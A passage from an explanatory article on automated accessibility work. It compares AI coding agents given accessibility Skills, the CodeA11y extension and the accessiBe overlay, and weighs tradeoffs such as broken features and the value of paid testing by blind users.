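The travel journal had the most faulty elements but gave the testers the least trouble. One likely reason is that most violations in the study involved contrast, which matters to people with low vision but not to someone listening to a screen reader. Three testers are too few to measure how well checkers predict blind people's experience in general, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat a violation count as a measure of how hard a website is to use for any particular group.

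The accessibility instructions came from "Skills", files of guidance that an agent can consult while it works. The team rebuilt 24 of the websites with a general accessibility Skill and again with one that included scripts for checking contrast:

| | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
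| Feature tests passed | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |

Both Skills helped, but no website became free of violations, and the general Skill broke many features. It also led some agents to change the buttons' names in the code to more descriptive ones that no longer matched the visible words. The new names may help a blind visitor, but someone who controls the computer by voice may say the word on the button and find that nothing happens.

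### When imperfect automation is good enough

Mowar and colleagues argue that a tool can do more good than harm without being perfectly accurate. This is a serious argument because almost 96% of popular home pages fail automatic tests. Disabled people can't wait for every developer to become an expert, and many small businesses will never pay for a full manual test.

The argument holds for CodeA11y, since novices would otherwise probably have used ordinary Copilot, and the extension improved their code without making the work noticeably harder. It probably also holds for the contrast Skill, which removed about two-thirds of contrast violations with a small average loss of working features. It is much weaker for the general Skill. On the meal planner, the share of feature tests passed fell from 93% to 63%, and a well-labelled form is little help to a blind visitor if it doesn't save the recipe.

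Whether an overlay does more good than harm depends on what the website's owner would otherwise have done. If the owner would have done nothing, and the overlay adds a few correct labels without disrupting anyone's screen reader, blind visitors are better off. But an owner who believes the overlay has made the website fully compliant has no reason to pay for further repairs, so accessiBe's marketing mattered to disabled people as well as to its customers. If the overlay were sold as a partial aid, it would be less likely to take the place of better repairs.

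In sign language translation and speech recognition, the usual tests fit some intended users badly. WCAG was written with disabled people's needs in mind, but problems arise when people treat the machine-testable part as the whole standard. Because WCAG is a formal standard, the FTC also had something definite to compare accessiBe's claims with.

More testing by disabled people would therefore help directly with this problem, while replacing WCAG would do little to solve it. Testing need not be expensive. Huq and colleagues paid each blind tester $60 for a 90-minute session. A year of accessiBe's standard plan would have paid for eight of these sessions, although the site owner would still have needed someone to fix the problems the testers found.
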